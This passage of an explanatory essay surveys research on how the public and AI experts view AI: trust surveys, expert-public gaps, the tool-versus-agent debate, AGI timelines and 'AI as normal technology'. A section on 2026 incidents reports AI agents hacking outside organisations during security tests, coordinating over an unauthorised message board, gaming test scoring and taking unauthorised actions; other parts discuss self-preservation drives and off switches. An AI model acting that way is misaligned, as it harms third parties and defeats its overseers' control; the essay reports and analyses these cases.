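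The paper's abstract attributes these figures to the metaphors and the warmth, competence and humanlike qualities they implied. But over half of the explained variation came from age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI, which together explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% in willingness to adopt AI. The choice of metaphor added 3 percentage points for trust and 2 for adoption, and the scores for implied qualities added another 6 and 5.

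These amounts are modest. If you guessed each participant's trust in AI using everything in the model, your typical error would be only about 11% smaller than if you guessed the average every time. Slightly less than half of that improvement would come from the metaphors and their scores.

That leaves 79% of the variation in trust and 82% of the variation in willingness to adopt unexplained. Some of it may come from people's jobs, their politics or a bad experience with a chatbot. Some is probably measurement error, since a single sentence scored by software is a crude record of how someone thinks about AI. The small share explained therefore doesn't show that mental models are unimportant.

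People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, and those who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more. But the metaphors may partly express people's existing trust or distrust rather than cause it, since someone who calls AI a thief is already complaining about it. Cheng and colleagues say they can't tell from their data, because they didn't follow the same people over time.

Overall, people who used humanlike metaphors for AI tended to trust it slightly more, but women used these metaphors more than men did and trusted AI less.

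Metaphors can change opinions on other subjects. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read crime described as a "virus" were more likely to favour rehabilitation than those who read it described as a "beast". The researchers chose which metaphor people read, so the readers' existing views couldn't explain the difference.

### What a poll about "AI" measures

Many people who answer questions about AI products say they don't know which products those are. In the Ipsos survey, 40% of Americans disagreed that they knew which products and services use AI, but 83% gave an opinion on whether such products do more good than harm, so at least 23% did both.

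A general question can also hide strong views about a particular use. In Britain, 38% told Ipsos that they trusted AI not to discriminate, and 37% said the same of people. But the mostly British participants in the call-centre experiment thought it much less fair for AI to judge Chris than for a manager to do so. The two results don't contradict each other, because fairness covers more than discrimination.

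Trends are even harder to interpret. Suppose 60% of people approve of chatbots and 30% approve of software that screens job applicants, and nobody changes their mind about either. If the share who think of chatbots when they hear "AI" rises from 30% to 70%, and the rest think of the screening software, approval of "AI" will rise from 39% to 51%.

Pollsters who ask about a particular system should say what job it does, since in the experiments the job mattered more than the label. They can also randomly assign different labels to parts of the sample and see whether the answers change. If they keep an old question about "AI" to compare answers with past years, they could ask people afterwards what they had in mind, which would at least show whether the mix of things people pictured had changed.

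## Where experts and the public differ

AI experts are far more likely than the American public to expect to gain from AI. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report that 76% of experts and 24% of US adults thought increased use of AI was more likely to benefit than harm them. Another 15% of experts and 43% of the public expected harm, and most of the rest weren't sure. The figures come from two Pew Research Center surveys in the second half of 2024, one of 5,410 adults and one of 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them.

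Pew asked people to answer this question "thinking about yourself", and AI may well help an AI researcher's career while putting a cashier out of work. Both groups could be right about themselves, so the 52-point gap doesn't show that either is mistaken about the technology.

The 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly review of the field, gives a similar pair of figures: 73% of experts and 23% of the public expect AI to have a good effect on jobs. These figures match the responses to another question in the same Pew surveys, which asked about half of each sample what impact AI would have over the next 20 years on "how people do their jobs". That question is about the way people work, not the number of jobs. When Pew asked about the number of jobs, 39% of experts expected fewer and 19% expected more. Some experts evidently think AI will improve people's jobs and also reduce the number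 of them.

| Pew's question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a good effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will have a good effect on the US | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a good effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| AI would drive people around better than a paid driver | 51% | 19% |
| AI would decide who gets a loan better than the people who do it now | 41% | 19% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
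| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

The experts were much more hopeful than the public about work and medicine, but about as worried about bias, false information and weak regulation.

### The same futures, rated by both groups

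Pew mostly asked about broad subjects. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) covered 71 specific things AI might do or cause within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. The journal version appeared in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The participants were 119 academic AI experts, most working in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public (the paper's summary gives 1,110).

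Each person rated 15 of the scenarios, chosen at random, on several six-point scales. The researchers converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100. These are the averages:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How likely it is | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| How risky it is for me | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| How useful it is | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| How good or bad it would be overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The differences between the groups matter more here than the absolute ratings, because everyone would have rated a list with fewer disasters more favorably.

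Brauner and colleagues also wanted to know how much risk and benefit each count towards the last rating, which they call value. They averaged each person's answers, which gave everyone one score for risk, one for benefit and one for value. Then they looked for the formula that best predicted people's value scores from the other two. On the scale used in the table, the results were:

- **Experts:** value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
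- **Public:** value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does. If two experts have equal benefit scores but one's risk score is 10 points higher, that expert's value score is about 2 points lower under the formula. For two members of the public, the difference is 3.6 points. Benefit counts about 3.2 times as much as risk among experts and 1.9 times as much among the public.

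Experts like AI more than the public does because the two groups disagree about how risky and how useful these futures are, not because they weigh risk and benefit differently. Putting the public's average risk and benefit scores into the experts' formula gives an overall value of −20.1, close to the public's actual −19.7. The experts' smaller penalty for risk is cancelled out by their lower starting point of −10.1.

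The difference in weights also depends on whether you compare people or scenarios. The formulas above compare people, but in an appendix the researchers compared scenarios, using each group's average ratings of each one. In that analysis, both groups marked down riskier scenarios by about the same amount (the weight on risk was −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public), while benefit counted somewhat more for experts (0.795 against 0.710).

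### Agreement and disagreement on particular scenarios

| Within ten years... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 91 | 68 | −92 | −66 |
| AI controls what messages we receive | 65 | 52 | −40 | −41 |
| AI drives cars by itself | 60 | 69 | 50 | 4 |
| AI carries out medical diagnoses | 79 | 47 | 61 | 16 |
| AI decides who gets an important loan | 68 | 36 | −17 | −33 |
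| AI prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | −59 | −33 |
| AI acts according to moral concepts | 11 | −32 | 46 | −14 |
| AI is humorous | 44 | −18 | 32 | 10 |
| AI has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 | −23 | −37 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | 18 | −51 | −46 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |

Both groups thought criminal misuse was likely and very bad, and they gave nearly identical value ratings to AI that controls our messages. Both approved of AI diagnosing illness, though the experts did so much more strongly. They disagreed most about the likelihood of three outcomes. The public thought it much more likely that AI would escape control, while the experts thought it much more likely that AI would improve our health (69 against 20) or favour some groups over others.

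Across all 71 scenarios, the correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.86 for value and 0.73 for likelihood, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. So experts and the public broadly agreed about which futures were better and which were likelier, even where their ratings were far apart.

The experts' averages were more spread out than the public's, which Brauner and colleagues take as a sign of more nuanced judgement. The difference may also reflect uncertainty among the public, since the scales had no "don't know" option and an unsure person would probably choose an answer near the middle.

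The public's rating for the destruction of humanity supports this. Its average value was −43, which is only moderately bad, and people probably consider that outcome worse than that. The experts' averages are also less precise, because only about 25 experts rated each scenario.

The researchers also grouped the scenarios by how people had rated them and found two main clusters, according to Petrova (2026) in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*. One contained supportive systems, such as health monitors, which both experts and the public generally liked. The other contained systems that act on their own in politics or war, which the public was quicker than experts to treat as a severe threat. Petrova dates the survey to early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, so opinions may have changed since.

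### Four explanations of the gap

Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* cites a University College London survey in which many AI researchers said the public is wary of AI because it doesn't know enough. In the same article, Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, replies that people have nuanced views that don't depend on technical detail. In a British survey that Modhvadia co-authored, 61% had heard of LLMs but only 18% knew that AI could help decide who gets welfare benefits. That is a real gap in knowledge, but learning about the welfare systems probably wouldn't make everyone less wary.

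Other evidence on how knowledge affects views of AI is mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite two studies on this. Lee and colleagues (2024) found that people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier, while Novozhilova and colleagues (2024) found that people more familiar with AI trusted it more. Experience with AI may matter as much as theoretical knowledge. In Pew's surveys, 98% of experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among those users, 61% of experts and 33% of the public had found chatbots extremely or very helpful.

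If experts and the public differ because experts know more, teaching a random half of a public sample how AI works should move that half's answers towards the experts'. They should become more worried about some things, such as AI that favours certain groups, and less worried about losing control of AI. If the course simply made people like AI more, that would be evidence that it had worked as advertising.

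The second explanation is personal stake, since experts earn their living from AI. Some of the widest gaps in Pew's surveys were on productivity, personal benefit and how people do their jobs. Employers seem to matter too: 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. But university experts were nearly as likely as company experts to expect personal benefit (75% against 80%). Experts were also about as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for software engineers (50% against 48%), whose work is close to their own. Surveying people who understand AI well but stand to lose from it, such as translators trained in machine learning, would be a good test. If stake explains the gap, they should answer more like the public.

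The gap also depends on who counts as an expert. Only 12% of the experts Pew identified completed the survey, and of those, 74% were men, 40% were students and 66% worked at universities. Men in both groups were more hopeful than women, but giving the public sample the experts' balance of men and women would raise the share expecting personal benefit only from 24% to about 28%. Half the experts were Asian, and 44% of Asian adults in the public survey, which reached mainly English speakers, expected to benefit. Matching the experts' ethnic mix would raise the public figure to about 35%. Female experts, at 64%, were still twice as likely to expect a benefit as men in the general public, at 31%.

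People who like AI are more likely to go into the field, and a survey taken after they have become experts can't separate their initial attitudes from the effect of what they learned. Researchers could follow students from before their first AI course and compare them with students of another subject. If the future AI specialists were already much more hopeful at the start, knowledge would explain less of the gap between experts and the public than it seems to.

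The last explanation is that the two groups have different things in mind when they think of AI. Pew asked experts how often people in the US interact with AI, and 79% said at least several times a day. When Pew asked the public about their own use, 27% said the same. The experts were presumably counting systems that most people don't notice. Pew also began the public's survey by describing AI as designed to learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. The published expert questions include no such description.

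If this were the whole explanation, the gap should disappear when both groups judge the same system. But when both groups judged the same task, experts were still more than twice as likely as the public to say AI would do better at driving or deciding loans. They may still have pictured different machines doing the task, though. A stricter test would show everyone the same loan program and its record of mistakes, then ask whether a bank should use it. Any remaining gap would need another explanation.

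### Algorithms and robots

A popular version of this last explanation is that experts picture algorithms and the public pictures robots. The best evidence for it is *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, a study in which information technology professionals and other people rated how typical 50 examples of AI were. Most people, for instance, think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, though they know that both are birds. The professionals gave high ratings to "invisible AI" and thought of AI mainly as a set of algorithmic systems. The others gave high ratings to "visible AI" and thought of systems that imitate the functions of living things.

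This difference is real, but it concerns IT professionals, who may know little more about AI research than other people do. The example people consider typical also isn't necessarily the first one they think of. In Pew's 2026 survey, far more Americans thought first of chatbots than of robots. Some people do have films in mind, but this is a difference within the public. Communications of the ACM describes research at the University of Texas at Austin in which people who found AI in entertainment realistic were more likely to imagine emotional partners or apocalyptic robots than job losses or surveillance.

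Experts consider human qualities as well as code when they reason about AI. For *Reflection of Its Creators* (2024), a study led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups described AI by referring to "humanness", the traits they thought set people apart from other intelligent things. Both also talked about AI as something people make and use, and so as an ethical matter. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary of the interviews, people in both groups thought AI was efficient but found it hard to trust because it couldn't reproduce human empathy. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the groups held similar views but expressed them slightly differently. The 45 interviews were too few to measure how common each view is.

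The German ratings partly fit the popular story, since the public thought a conscious or uncontrollable AI much more likely than the experts did. In Pew's surveys, too, 40% of the public and 25% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would think on its own within 20 years. But the German public gave its highest likelihood ratings to self-driving cars and criminal misuse, and on average thought AI consciousness unlikely. The German experts were also more inclined than the public to expect AI to behave like a person, giving higher likelihood ratings to AI that is funny, follows moral concepts, understands emotions or keeps old people company.

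## Whether researchers see AI as a tool or as an agent

Experts also disagree with one another about what kind of thing AI will turn out to be. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and concluded that they hold two distinct views. In one, AI is a controllable tool, and in the other it is an uncontrollable agent. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.)

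Severin Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and estimated the response rate at 10%. Most recipients had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field also emailed about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the Cambridge fellowship on AI risk where Field was then working. Most of the safety researchers came from that fellowship. Of the respondents who described their work, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. The safety researchers' average answers are consistent with a group of only seven people, so they are weak evidence about safety researchers elsewhere.

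The survey defined AGI as AI systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists". This is harder to meet than the usual definition in that very few people are that good at science, but easier in that the system needn't be able to do anything else.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns are averages.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
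|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing approaches to machine learning can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
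| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups gave similar answers about whether AI will develop self-preservation drives, the most agent-like idea on the list. They differed much more on whether the risks are overstated and whether an off switch would always work. So they seem to disagree more about how dangerous an AI agent would be than about whether AI will be one.

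Field found the two views by measuring the correlation between answers to each pair of questions. Field linked two statements if people who agreed with one also tended to agree with the other, with a correlation of at least 0.25 that was unlikely to be chance. The statements about overstated risks, tools without goals and the off switch formed the "tool" cluster. The statements about self-preservation and concern over catastrophe formed the "agent" cluster. People who wanted AGI sooner leaned towards the "tool" view.

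This method sorts statements rather than people, and a correlation of 0.25 is weak. Answers to one question would explain only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other. Many people also fit neither camp. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both, assuming the same people answered both questions. The two views are compatible, just as someone can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of plane crashes and still want engineers to worry about them.

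Researchers can also worry about catastrophe without seeing AI as an agent. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an earlier survey of people working on AI safety and governance, who judged five routes to disaster about equally likely. Two involved AI systems pursuing their own goals. Two others were a war between countries over AI and deliberate misuse, and a perfectly obedient tool could lead to either.

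### Does reading about the risks make people worry?

Field also asked how well people knew AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. For example, a delivery robot can't deliver anything while unplugged, so it would have a reason to avoid being unplugged even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving.

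At least 37% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, not 21% as the paper's abstract states. The 21% are the people who knew the idea well or fairly well. In the paper's table, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The share who had heard of it could be a good deal higher than 37%, because the 63% includes people who had only heard of it.

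People who knew such terms were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may therefore come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

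The seven safety researchers account for part of this difference. Their average on the off-switch statement was 1.29, too low for any of them to have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 21%. That is still well below 41%, but the 21% would be based on fewer than 20 people, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

Even a solid correlation wouldn't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and the writers who coined these terms were mostly worried themselves. The correlation also wouldn't show that the worry is justified. People who can explain how greenhouse gases trap heat probably worry more about the climate, and people who can name the twelve astrological houses probably believe more in astrology, but only climate science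 is sound.

Some evidence suggests that people worried about AI risk seek the subject out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a Harvard event on AI risk, attendees' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The attendees weren't all researchers and the wording differed slightly, but a gap that large is hard to explain without self-selection.

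Field's survey included a small experiment on the effect of reading. Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random, including a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell and a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise concern more than the article did. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, since reading an excerpt for five minutes is a poor substitute for knowing the literature, and only 87 people got past that part of the survey.

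Another result from the same survey is stronger evidence against it. Just over half of the respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, but 63% knew next to nothing about instrumental convergence, so at least 14% must have accepted the idea while barely knowing the term for it.

### Tools with general intelligence

One of Field's respondents wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", meaning that a system can have a lot of one without the other. People had been arguing about this for years. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, didn't recommend donating to the institute, which hoped to give a future AGI goals compatible with human ones. One of his objections was that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent with goals.

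Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes. It gives each route a score and displays the best one, and the driver can take it or ignore it. He thought a much more intelligent system could work in the same way:

1. The system calculates which action would best achieve some aim, given the data it has.
2. A tool then explains the calculation to a person. An agent carries out the action.

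Tools and agents differ only in the second step, so a tool could in principle be as general as any agent. If someone asked it how to cure a disease, it would describe an experiment and its likely results, and a person would decide whether to run it. Karnofsky thought that such a system would be far safer because it would have no reason to deceive anyone, and that it should be our default picture of AGI.

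However, explaining the calculation may be the hard part. If a system recommends a molecule for reasons no chemist can follow, whoever approves the trial has to trust the system. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that a summary might leave out a plan's most important drawback, and that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, questioned whether general ability had to be in a single system. He imagined a large collection of services, each with a limited job, such as translating text or designing an engine. One service would develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover almost any task, and AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. Some of the services developed this way would be agents built for particular jobs.

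Translation illustrates Drexler's distinction between knowledge and ambition. A superb translator might need to know more chemistry and history than any person, but its job ends when the text is translated, so it doesn't need long-term plans. Drexler accepted that such services could help people do terrible things or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. But he saw little reason to build a self-modifying AGI agent when the services could already provide all of its supposed benefits.

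The main reply to both of them is that people want things done, rather than advice about doing them. According to the essay, people who use Google Maps really want to be at their destination without having driven there, not to get good directions. People also slow work down. If a human reviewer accounts for half the time a job takes, infinitely fast software can only double the speed, and a competitor who drops the review will win the business.

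*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its actions can decide which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up, all of which help it learn. An agent can also do whatever a tool can by choosing only to give advice. This may be right about ability, but it doesn't make agents safe, since an agent that can limit itself to advice won't necessarily do so.

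A shorter post, *Tools want to become agents*, points out that the tool may be the most capable resource its user has. If so, the best plan the tool can find might be to put itself in charge of the work.

The commercial prediction has come true. Companies now sell agents that operate ordinary software and write programs with little supervision, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand. Karnofsky had considered that people might rush to build agents to gain power. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore research on safe goals, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. This answer is reasonable if only a few rogue programmers are rushing, but less so when agents are a main product of the largest AI companies.

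Drexler expected AI to gain a wide range of abilities mainly through combining specialised services, but a single language model now translates, writes code and explains tax forms. He was right that companies would sell agents as products, and that a system can know a great deal without having long-term aims, as when a chatbot translates a letter and then stops.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

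Field's respondents answered before the AI agents of 2026 existed. In the summer of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests.

In OpenAI's case, agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three outside researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests and found three incidents in which its model Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the internet.

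Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". After Anthropic's disclosure, he wrote in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the lessons were the same. One of the METR investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". McKerchar emphasizes people's failure to contain the AI, while the investigator emphasizes the AI itself.

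Anthropic has accepted both explanations. According to TechSpot, it admitted a "failure of operational security" and acknowledged that its models are not "perfectly aligned". Poor containment explains its three incidents well, since a properly isolated model couldn't have reached a real company. But it doesn't explain a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model took a series of actions that nobody had authorised.

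The incidents are strong evidence against picturing today's systems as tools that wait for each instruction. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* objects that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. That's true, but a system that hacks for days after one prompt is an agent in the ordinary sense, regardless of who chose the goal.

These incidents are much weaker evidence that AI develops drives of its own. In Anthropic's three cases, the testers had told Claude to break into a target, and it broke into the wrong one. METR judged that OpenAI's agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Both behaviours can be explained without assuming that the AI wanted to survive. Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated incidents and noted that one model recognised a real target and stopped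 without prompting.

TechSpot reports that Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 reviewed. Most runs presumably never led to a real system, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it comes across them. The models also ran without the safeguards in the public versions.

These incidents make the belief that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI look less plausible. No model resisted, but Anthropic found its three cases by searching old records, and people won't use an off switch if they don't know that anything is wrong.

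Karnofsky could fairly say that his kind of tool wouldn't have broken into anything, because someone would have had to carry out each step. But the people running Anthropic's tests thought the models were cut off from the internet, and a reviewer who believed the same might well have approved every step.

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether the models' behaviour comes from particular rounds of reinforcement learning. If it does, developers may be able to change the training and keep the agent under control. *Aren't AIs just tools?* claims instead that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. If that is right, the behaviour will be harder to remove without making the product worse.

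### When researchers expect AGI

Some researchers think of the tool and the agent as successive stages. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a gradual path from programs that help with coding to systems that do AI research on their own. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. These proportions probably don't hold for the whole field, because many of the 182 people invited were chosen for their work on self-improving AI or related subjects.

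Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected large obstacles. To explain the disagreement, company researchers said they had repeatedly watched confident objections fail, and academics pointed out that companies have to impress investors. One academic also said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People in both settings face some pressure over what they say.

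The most recent large set of dates for AGI comes from a panel that answered in April and May 2026, a few months before OpenAI released Astra. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the expert median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

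The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree at some point this century. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. The panel was predicting when it would agree, which could be years after the machine is built, judging by the arguments over Astra.

Earlier surveys show how much the dates depend on the question. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions as in 2016 and 2022. The median date for an even chance of machines that can do every task better than people was 2047. A year earlier it had been 2060, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). But the 2023 median for automating every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so this date should be no later than the one for tasks, but respondents seem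 to imagine something different when they think about whole jobs.

The median date also depends on the method of analysis. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts had to fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement.

Many researchers also doubted that the methods of the time could produce AGI. In a survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to do so. Similarly, only 27% of respondents in Field's survey thought existing approaches could produce AGI. The doubters may still have expected AGI to arrive through a new method.

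Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, refused to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey because he objected to its framing. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. He thought almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth having at least one survey on whether AI researchers think extinction is a real concern.

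Dietterich is right about questions that assume the machine will exist, because someone who thinks it impossible has no good way to answer. But the question behind the 5% figure for extinction or disempowerment asked only about "future AI advances", so a sceptic could have answered zero. His wider complaint still applies, because few respondents had carefully analysed the risk and the question didn't ask them how the catastrophe would happen.

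Experts have also underestimated AI progress in some of their short-term predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. In the 2026 panel, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

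Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted AI's progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected them later, so recent progress does not by itself show that AGI will also come sooner than experts expect. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks the tests measure most of what matters and the other doesn't.

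## AI as normal technology and AI as coming superintelligence

The two most developed accounts of AI's future happened to come out two weeks apart in April 2025. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by December 2027. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland.

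Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial or narrow. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. Someone who calls GPT-6 Astra an early AGI but expects organisations to take decades to adapt to it could still agree with them.

They use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to describe today's AI as a tool, to predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and to recommend that people treat it as something they can and should control. A reader could accept the description and still doubt the prediction.

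### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into stages:

1. **Invention:** researchers develop a new method, such as the LLM.
2. **Innovation:** companies turn the method into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code.
3. **Adoption:** people and firms start using the products and learn what they are good for.
4. **Diffusion:** use spreads through society, which may have to change its laws, jobs and organisations.

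A breakthrough in methods can come suddenly, but the later stages still take time. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

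One reason for the delay is the gap between capability and reliability, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap. A system may be able to do a task, but not reliably enough to be useful. The program AlphaZero learned superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, since a lost game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

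Tests can also hide the gap. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting what doctors already knew.

A hospital has to buy and install a tool for the narrow task of predicting sepsis, while a doctor can just open a general chatbot, so the chatbot spreads more easily. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a product can be available without people using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

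### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI. They see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent.

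Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that chess is an awkward case for them, because a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests. Their argument therefore holds only if most important work is unlike chess. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on training and tools as well as biology, and that simple tools already extract nearly all the useful information from the available data, a dispute that only testing can settle.

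The distinction matters because people worry that AI's growing abilities will give it power, and that its power will lead to loss of control. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, or training AI to act as its makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power. For example, a company might let an agent read invoices and draft payments but give it no access to the bank account. The agent couldn't make a payment without getting round that barrier, however capable it became.

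Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could get around the barrier. An AI with superhuman hacking ability might, but Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on defenders having AI too.

### How *AI 2027* gets to superintelligence

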